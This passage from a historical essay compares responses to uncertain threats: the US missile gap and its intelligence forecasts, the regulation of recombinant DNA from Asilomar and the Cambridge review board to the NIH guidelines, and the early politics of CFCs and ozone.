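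The British case also fits awkwardly with Schweller's theory, which blames underbalancing on division at home. Parts of the case match the theory well. Leaders disagreed about how dangerous Germany was, the opposition feared its own government's soldiers, and Baldwin said openly that he had waited for the voters. Yet the National Government had one of the largest majorities in British history, and its officials agreed on the most likely enemy by February 1934. After 1935, it was mostly a settled policy that held rearmament back. A powerful Treasury applied that policy consistently and defended it with a reasoned theory of how Britain would win a long war. A less coherent government might well have spent more, because each service would have found it easier to get its way.

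Schweller's account fits the army best. Britain did too little there, and memories of the trenches made ministers reluctant to plan for another war on the Continent. But Britain spent heavily on air rearmament, and it had come to overrate Germany's bombers. By 1938, French intelligence ranked only Germany's rearmament spending above Britain's. Calling the whole record underbalancing hides the fact that the same cabinet prepared for air attack years before it prepared for a land war on the Continent.

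## The American missile gap, 1955 to 1961: arming against a danger that was not there

American analysts in the 1950s overestimated Soviet forces from the start, whereas British analysts had underrated the German air force in 1934 before overrating it by 1938. The Americans forecast a large Soviet fleet of long-range bombers. When it did not appear, they forecast a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union to the United States in about half an hour. The CIA released many of the secret papers in 2011. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, introduces the collection, which also contains an internal history by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, and a chapter from *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) by the journalist Fred Kaplan.

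### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, American air attachés in Moscow counted 28 Bison heavy bombers flying past. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many as they showed. They worked out the floor space of the Fili plant in Moscow, which made the Bisons, from captured German photographs. They also assumed that Fili worked two shifts, that its efficiency would grow at the same rate as that of American aircraft makers, and that a second plant would follow. The 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years.

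Kaplan points out that 500 missiles was also roughly the number American planners thought the Soviets would need for an all-out attack on American bases and cities. Analysts assumed Moscow wanted that ability, so they readily believed evidence that pointed to 500.

The CIA had no authority to analyse foreign forces, but its economists were allowed to work out what the Soviet military cost. They were used to reading factory serial numbers, and they noticed that the tail numbers in photographs of Bison bombers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Fili factory was apparently building the aircraft in batches of five, while the Air Force estimate assumed ten, so the Soviets had about half as many as estimated. Air Force officers replied that the sample was too small. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past foreign attachés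 twice, though nobody has confirmed it. The Soviet heavy bomber force never reached half the predicted size.

### Sputnik and the Gaither Report

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October. Sputnik was a focusing event, and anyone with a shortwave radio could hear it. It showed that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, but not how many they could make or meant to deploy. In November, US intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

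There was no solid evidence for this forecast either. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially kept the old figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". The CIA economists, who had been right about the bombers, accepted the new forecast. They had never doubted that the Soviets wanted a force large enough to attack the United States, and a switch to missiles would explain why the expected bombers had not appeared.

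That same month Eisenhower received a report from outside experts whom his administration had asked in the spring to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. The Security Resources Panel (1957), better known as the Gaither committee after its first chairman, went well beyond that question. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The measures it considered most urgent would cost $19 billion over five years. They included getting bombers into the air within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning, dispersing them to more bases, and raising the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600. The panel proposed another $25 billion to protect civilians with air defences and a nationwide system of fallout shelters. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year. The panel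 admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and asked for better intelligence, but it called the risk of waiting unacceptable.

In January 1958, Eisenhower's advisers argued about what voters would accept, as ministers in Britain had, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. The head of civil defence said that shelters would cost $22.5 billion, or about $125 a person, and might save 50 million lives. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought that building them would weaken the country's will to retaliate and frighten its allies. Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, said his hometown had just voted down a modest bond issue for civil defence. He thought the public would support a large shelter programme only after "a terrific scare by the Administration". Budget officials calculated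 that the country could afford the panel's most urgent measures without new taxes, but that adding shelters would produce a five-year deficit of $19 billion.

Eisenhower did not give the public that scare, and the government never built the nationwide system. But the Washington Post printed most of the panel's recommendations in December. The report itself stayed classified until 1973, according to War Room, a US Army War College publication.

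### The forecasts and the count

Parkinson and Potter compare several forecasts with the number of launchers analysts later established. By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a joint estimate, so the table's main estimate for that month is the CIA's, which also appears in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The first figures for September 1961 describe Soviet strength at about that time, not a forecast.

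| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Launchers later established | 4 | | 91 | |

In February 1960, US intelligence agencies forecast 35 to 50 times as many Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961, only about sixteen months ahead, as there turned out to be. Their forecast for mid-1963 was more accurate, at four or five times the actual number.

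The first Soviet ICBM, which Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket but a poor weapon. Crews could not keep its super-cooled fuel in the missile for long, and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. They went on testing the SS-6, which was also their main space rocket, and American analysts took the tests as a sign that the Soviets would soon deploy it widely. A 1961 intelligence memorandum, which the State Department has published, acknowledges that the estimates had assumed that the Soviets would steadily deploy first-generation missiles.

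### Missing evidence and interested parties

By the summer of 1958 the CIA knew of only six Soviet ICBM tests, a clue that the forecasts were too high. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, had heard from friends in the Air Force that there had been many more tests and that CIA staff were hiding them from their director, Allen Dulles. An investigation found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier's sources may have been counting tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier objected that six could not be right, because Convair needed about twenty tests before a missile was ready for service, and the Soviets were supposed to have 100 ICBMs in service by 1959 or 1960. It was a good argument, but over the next few months Dulles and his staff came to think that the forecast was wrong.

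In August 1959 a panel of outside experts advising Dulles found that the Soviets had conducted 15 missile tests since its previous meeting, not the 20 to 30 it had expected. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought that 400 to 500 missiles might be operational by late 1962. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated from American experience that a force of about 500 would need up to half a million construction workers. Nobody had seen signs of construction on that scale. In April 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range.

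The Air Force concluded that the United States was looking for Soviet missiles in the wrong places. It could have been right, since spy planes had not covered most of the Soviet Union, but almost no amount of searching could have disproved the claim. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged such fears with frequent boasts. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact, much as Baldwin had relied on Hitler's claim of parity in 1935.

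Each service also had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would mostly run. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funds, and in August 1960 they forecast only 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. Those were the best forecasts anyone made that year, but few people took them seriously, because the Army and Navy had an obvious motive for low numbers and the Navy's chief analyst had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Discounting claims from interested parties would therefore have excluded the most accurate forecasts.

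Outside experts were no better placed to judge. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the Air Force. RAND's strategists received only the Air Force figures. They thought it was cautious to test their conclusions against an attack with 150 Soviet missiles, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, RAND's Albert Wohlstetter set aside comparisons of missile numbers and argued that what mattered was whether American forces could survive a first strike. But according to Kaplan, his pessimism rested on the same intelligence.

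### Campaigning on a secret

Lanphier had taken his story to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator from Missouri who had been Secretary of the Air Force and hoped to be president. On 29 August 1958 Symington told Eisenhower that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower was unmoved. He had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and had learned how many of its assumptions had failed. Unlike anyone in Congress, he also knew about the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union from about 80,000 feet since 1956.

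Eisenhower could not use the photographs to defend himself. Publishing them would have meant admitting that American aircraft were violating Soviet airspace, and the Soviets would have had to respond publicly to flights they had so far protested privately. So he could only ask people to trust him. The Democrats, who were hearing mainly the Air Force's figures, concluded that he was complacent or badly informed.

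A Senate hearing in January 1960 made things worse. The year before, McElroy had testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, now said there was no gap, because analysts had begun to estimate what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. The new method was better, but Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing, wanted to know why the administration had switched, and it looked as though officials had done so because they disliked the old result. Dulles spent hours defending the lower forecast, which was still far too high.

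John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in the Senate in 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), Christopher Preble argues that the issue also suited Kennedy's economic message, since more defence spending promised jobs in struggling industrial areas. According to John Helgerson's CIA history *Getting to Know the President* (1996), when CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy in July 1960, Kennedy asked how the country stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him that the Defense Department was the proper authority. Kennedy beat Richard Nixon by less than 0.2 percentage points, so almost any issue might have decided the election. Two and a half weeks after the inauguration, the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no gap, or that any gap favoured the United States. The White House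 disowned the remark.

### What the cameras could settle

The U-2 took excellent photographs, but each flight covered only a narrow strip of territory. In August 1957 one located the ICBM test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and another returned two days after the Soviet announcement to photograph it in detail. Analysts reasoned that operational missiles would have to be near railways, because only trains could move them, but that still left a great deal of track to search. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet complaints and partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, two suspected ICBM sites, and the flights ended.

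Bird and Bird describe the problem as one of proving a negative. A single photograph could have shown that the Soviets had deployed an ICBM, but to show that they had deployed very few, analysts had to photograph most of the places where missiles might be. Corona, a satellite programme Eisenhower approved in February 1958, made that possible. After more than a dozen failed or partial attempts, a satellite returned a capsule of film in August 1960 with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but analysts already knew from the test range what a launch site looked like. By the summer of 1961 they could identify real sites and rule out many suspected ones. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

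On 21 September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. The State Department's edition of *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) shows how much they still had to infer. They had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas most likely to hold ICBMs, and two of the five confirmed or possible sites were in places nobody had suspected. Photographs could not reveal what Soviet leaders planned to build next, and the analysts still believed Moscow wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The Air Force dissented again, but the forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 turned out to be right.

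The September estimate still put the Soviet Union's medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe, and estimated that it could attack the United States with bombers and submarines. But it no longer supported the fear that the Soviets had enough missiles to disarm SAC in a surprise attack. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, leaked the new figures. In October Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviets could do by striking first.

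### What the false alarm cost

It is hard to say how much fear of a missile gap added to the American arsenal, because the United States would have built a sizeable missile force without it. In March 1961 Kennedy raised the planned number of Polaris submarines, each carrying 16 nuclear missiles, from 19 to 29. By 1967 the country had 41 of them, along with 1,054 ICBMs, of which 1,000 were Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Strategic Air Command had wanted far more, about 10,000 Minuteman missiles according to Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network.

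McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans, but he defended the 1961 decisions as a reasonable response to uncertainty. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) makes that defence hard to accept in full. Officials knew there was no gap well before they settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and Ball attributed the number largely to bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. Kennedy had also campaigned on the gap, which made it harder for him to cut the missile programme once it was clear that the gap did not exist.

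The most serious harm may have come from the Soviet reaction. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts of Soviet forces in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By October 1972 the Soviets had about 1,500 ICBM launchers. They would surely have built many anyway, especially after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Penkovsky had warned that a large force would come eventually. But the American build-up gave them a reason to build more missiles, and to build them faster.

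Some of the spending was worthwhile even though the forecasts were wrong. Bombers parked together on a few bases were vulnerable to the bombers the Soviets already had. Putting crews on alert and dispersing aircraft dealt with that weakness, and missiles on submarines made a surprise attack much less tempting for either side. The United States could not wait for proof before developing new missiles. Work on Minuteman began in 1958 and the first ones entered service in late 1962, so a president who had waited for the September 1961 estimate before starting would have been about three years late if the danger had been real. The decision about how many to build could have waited longer. A few hundred missiles that could survive an attack made sense under almost any forecast, while the case for a thousand or more depended on the high forecasts or on domestic politics.

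### Threat inflation and open debate

Political scientists use *threat inflation* to mean presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Much of the literature is about the Iraq war of 2003. In "Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas" (2004), Chaim Kaufmann challenged the theory that democracies avoid foolish wars because opponents, journalists and independent experts expose bad arguments. He argued that this scrutiny failed over Iraq because the president controlled the secret intelligence and had more authority on foreign policy than his critics, while the press and the opposition did little to challenge him. He listed circular reasoning as one sign of threat inflation, where officials infer weapons from hostile intentions and intentions from the weapons. Kaplan's account of the 500 bombers closely fits this pattern.

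Kaufmann described a later case in which the president promoted an exaggerated threat. During the missile gap, the president doubted the threat, while the opposition exaggerated it with help from part of his own military. Secrecy protected the exaggeration in both cases. Congress and the press debated the missile gap extensively, but the debate failed to correct the error because the people with the best evidence could not show it and the people arguing loudest had something to gain from alarm.

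Not everyone who was wrong about Soviet missiles was inflating the threat. No agency dissented from the 1957 forecast, and Bird and Bird call the estimates behind the gap "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the estimates of 1957 to 1960 contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. That view suits the CIA, but it is probably fair. In late 1957 analysts knew of a successful Soviet missile test and a satellite launch, and had almost no other information. By August 1960 they had searched for nearly three years without confirming any launch site outside the test range, yet the Air Force raised its forecast for 1963 from 640 missiles to 700.

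## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982: precaution before any harm was shown

Unlike the Air Force officers, who stood to gain from forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles, the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1973 and 1974 stood to lose from their warnings, because many of the experiments they wanted to stop were their own.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material from different organisms. They cut the pieces with a restriction enzyme, a protein that severs DNA at a particular sequence. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces it has cut will readily join. Scientists could now splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the plasmid and the foreign gene every time it divided.

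### Hazards nobody had seen

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students wanted to see whether SV40 genes would multiply in *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and that SV40 makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* experiment. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the evidence about SV40 in people was fairly reassuring. Some early polio vaccine had contained the virus, and by 1973 there was no sign of extra cancer among several million recipients.

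Scientists also feared that they might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce a toxin. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) lists eleven hazards discussed at the time, including harmful immune reactions to bacteria that carried animal genes. Few of the people doing the experiments were well placed to judge these hazards. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist who helped start the moratorium, recalled that most of them had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and did not know the usual procedures for avoiding infection.

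Nobody had observed any of these harms. In January 1977 the biochemist Maxine Singer told California legislators that safety rules were going ahead "in the absence of any demonstration that hazardous organisms can indeed result" (Singer (1977), in *Testimony/California State Legislature*).

### From a letter to graded rules

Singer had co-chaired a conference in June 1973 at which Herbert Boyer described splicing two plasmids together. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg. In a letter published in July 1974, his committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. It asked them only to think carefully before cloning ordinary animal DNA. The committee also asked the National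 Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Boyer and his collaborator Stanley Cohen also signed the letter, although they were not on the planning committee, according to the 2025 history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

About 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Fredrickson, who became director of NIH that year, describes the meeting as disorderly. When one working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked which of the group's members had handled organisms that could cause epidemics. They admitted to very little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to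 end without such rules, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

As Fredrickson notes, the experiments the scientists thought might be hazardous were also the ones that could show whether the hazard was real. Graded containment addressed this difficulty by letting most work go ahead under conditions that matched its estimated risk. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted a second safeguard, the use of bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and liability to the scientists, who became more determined to agree on rules of their own. The next day only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the organisers' statement. The day after that, an NIH committee adopted it as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

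NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment.

| Level | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access and precautions against airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air pressure lower than outside, and ventilated safety cabinets |
| P4 | Airlocks, sealed cabinets, and a shower on the way out |
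| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12 |
| EK2 | A weakened strain, with at most 1 cell in 100 million surviving outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness tests in animals had confirmed |

Random pieces of DNA from birds or most mammals needed P3 and EK2. Human DNA needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for potent toxins. NIH could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules, but it had no authority over private companies.

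### The Cambridge review board

Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to its plan for a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held a public hearing on the day NIH released its guidelines, at the request of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old adversary of the university. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, as Time's *Doomsday* reported the next year. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a radical scientists' group that opposed the research.

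The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter to the council, issued that August (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had not appointed experts. He wrote that scientists disagreed about the hazards, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He also rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to persuade the neutral members. He chose eight residents, including a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a public health nurse and a physician who specialised in infectious diseases. They had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

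Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week and worked like a jury. *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, in The Harvard Crimson, reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, researchers from Harvard and MIT campaigned for public support, gave city representatives tours of their laboratories and set up stalls in the street. Opponents replied in the local press, where one group wrote that death in a nuclear accident would at least be swift.

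In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under conditions slightly stricter than NIH's. It wanted every P3 experiment to use an EK2 strain. Its chairman, Daniel Hayes, said that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that requiring EK2 was one more precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher" (Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*). The biologist George Wald, a prominent opponent of the research, praised the board's "sober judgement", as did Matthew Meselson, who supported the research.

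Cambridge City Council passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* 9–0 on 7 February 1977, with Vellucci voting in favour. The ordinance created a city biohazards committee with the right to visit laboratories, set fines of $200 a day, and required institutions to try to detect whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. It prohibited experiments hazardous enough to need stricter containment than P3 with EK2. If NIH relaxed the requirements for an experiment, the change needed the city committee's approval.

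The moratorium lasted seven months and barely delayed Harvard, because its P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June. MIT, which already had some ready, lost time. The board discovered nothing new about the hazards, but the council, which had split 5–4, ended up unanimous, and people on both sides thought the board had taken their arguments seriously. Supporters of the research gave the more polished presentation, so the process may have favoured the side better able to prepare.

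### Why Congress passed nothing

In early 1977 there was near-consensus that some federal law was coming, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1977). The main gap in the NIH rules was that they did not bind industry. In the House, Paul Rogers proposed a two-year measure that would extend the rules to private laboratories (Zimmerman's staff memo, *The Recombinant DNA Act*). Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*).

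After Cambridge, universities cared most about preemption, which would make federal rules override state and local ones. Kennedy's bill let localities set stricter rules. A geneticist at the Stanford University School of Medicine (1977) complained to Kennedy in April that reopening the debate in every town would leave reasonable standards of safety "indeterminate". The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard withdrew its support from Rogers's bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause, and that the chairman of the parent committee then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a rival bill.

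The evidence changed while Congress was debating legislation. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had called for tighter restrictions in 1974 and then spent two years developing a weakened strain, told NIH in April 1977 that he no longer thought the ordinary K-12 strain could endanger the public. Scientists lobbied hard with findings like his, and in the autumn Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill (The Harvard Crimson (1977)). A House committee approved a compromise on preemption in 1978, but neither chamber passed a bill. No accident had forced a vote, and the NIH rules already covered most of the work. Many companies followed them voluntarily.

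### Testing the feared hazard

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to ask whether K-12 could become an epidemic organism. Volunteers who swallowed the bacteria had cleared them within days, and researchers who deliberately gave K-12 genes from disease-causing relatives had failed to make it dangerous. The specialists concluded that there was no serious risk of K-12 becoming an epidemic organism by accident. Fredrickson notes that the Asilomar working group had made similar calculations in 1975, but that the debate moved too fast for anyone to absorb them.

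Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of NIH tested Berg's original worry more directly. Working in a P4 laboratory, they cloned the DNA of polyoma virus in K-12. Polyoma infects mice in minute doses and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Mice that ate the bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected. Some other preparations did infect mice by injection, especially bacterial viruses that carried two joined copies of the polyoma genome, but they were far less infectious than polyoma itself. Martin and Rowe published the main results in 1979.

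The historian Susan Wright has argued that the scientists who planned the NIH risk tests wanted reassurance more than information. In a transcript she used, quoted by Grist, one participant says "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and another says that using known pathogens would be scientifically better but politically wrong. Grist also reports that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published those results. Wright's criticism is strong for other host organisms, which the tests did not cover. It is weaker for the decision NIH faced, because most laboratories were using K-12, and polyoma is so infectious that the experiment had a good chance of revealing a hazard.

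NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, and at about the same time added more non-scientists to its advisory committee. It then revised the guidelines roughly every three months. By 1980 most work with E. coli K-12 needed only P1 containment. In 1982 the committee considered making the rules voluntary, but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH grants, simplified them, and replaced the prohibitions with case-by-case review.

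### Was the precaution cheap and reversible?

The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered two classes of experiment. The containment rules were a greater burden, particularly for people who studied tumour viruses or human genes. In September 1978 a Harvard team under Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, because it needed a P4 room to clone the human insulin gene, but it cloned rat insulin by mistake. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, had just announced success with a gene that its partners had built chemically. The guidelines treated such genes more leniently than DNA from human cells.

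The rules could also be reversed, though not quickly. About eighteen months passed between the Falmouth meeting and the first real relaxation. It would probably have taken longer under Kennedy's bill, since a licensing commission would have had inspectors and a budget to defend. NIH only had to amend its guidelines, and a standing committee met regularly to consider changes.

It helped that there were few laboratories. In January 1977 Meselson spoke of only 12 NIH-funded sites outside Cambridge. It also helped that nearly all laboratories depended on public grants and that there was little commercial money in the field in 1974, though that changed fast. In 1980 the Swiss-based firm Biogen chose Cambridge for a plant partly because the city had already settled its rules, but within two weeks the city council had revived the review board to study manufacturing (The Harvard Crimson (1980)).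 The council regulated large-scale production the next year and Biogen still came, so clear local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

It is harder to say whether the precautions would have worked. Fredrickson thinks it unfair to judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm, and by the same reasoning the absence of harm is no evidence that containment was good enough. He mentions that several researchers broke their promise to handle hybrid viruses from NIH under agreed safeguards. In 1977 a University of California team used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. Neither lapse hurt anyone, but a dangerous organism would have been a much harder test of these arrangements.

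### What Asilomar left out

Berg chose the conference participants, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it ended. Science for the People sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) recounts that scholars of science have long called the meeting insular. The organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, excluding human genetic engineering and biological weapons.

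A broader agenda would almost certainly have prevented agreement in three and a half days, but the omission of weapons looks bad in hindsight. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) discusses the conference alongside the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. The Soviet Union, which had sent scientists to Asilomar, joined the treaty but secretly expanded a weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with Gilbert in the 1970s, thinks people exaggerated the danger of accidents and completely ignored deliberate misuse. When biologists returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, they invited ethicists, lawyers and security specialists and put biological weapons on the programme.

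That meeting also discussed mirror life. Natural proteins consist of "left-handed" building blocks and DNA of "right-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that such an organism would probably evade many immune defences and natural predators. They could not rule out lethal infections across "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024). They argued that nobody should build one without compelling evidence that it would be safe. They would still allow research on mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and might make useful drugs. Like Berg, some of the scientists were giving up an ambition of their own, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

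The group judged the technology to be at least a decade away, so this warning came much earlier in the technology's development than the 1974 warning, when the first spliced plasmids already existed. By late 2026 it had reached governments. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, published in Russian by KZ24.news, reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers had endorsed the concern. It also reports that British government advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed chemistry might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. The bacterium would find fewer usable nutrients, too.

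Researchers can use mirror molecules to investigate some of these doubts, but they cannot run an equivalent of the polyoma test without first building a mirror organism. Martin and Rowe could put a known mouse virus into a weakened bacterium and count the sick mice.

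## Ozone and climate: two atmospheric warnings with different politics

Atmospheric scientists had no equivalent of Martin and Rowe's mice because there is only one atmosphere. They had to work out what a gas would do to it from laboratory chemistry, computer models and measurements in which natural swings can hide a trend. The United States relied on this kind of evidence when it restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone, and in 1988 the Senate ratified a treaty against them with no votes against. Politicians of both parties at first took a similar interest in greenhouse gases. But by 2010, Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to say that the effects of global warming had begun.

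### Banning spray cans on a theory

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that neither burn nor poison people, which made them ideal for refrigerators and later for aerosol sprays, foams and cleaning electronics. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single fragment can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules, as the atmospheric scientist Daniel Albritton explains in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, so losing it would be dangerous, but nobody had yet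 measured any loss.

DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company also asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. But Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half.

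In 1977 Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, a standard well short of proof. The next year the EPA banned CFCs from non-essential aerosols, and American production of CFC aerosols fell by nearly 95%. Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, approvingly describes the ban in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) as fast, simple and cheap. People could picture skin cancer, and they gave up very little by switching to another spray.

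The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% to between 2% and 4% in its reports of 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In 1982 members of the American delegation to international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The estimates had fallen only because the models had changed. The danger had not shrunk, and CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams was growing fast enough to cancel out the reduction from spray cans.

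### The hole over Antarctica

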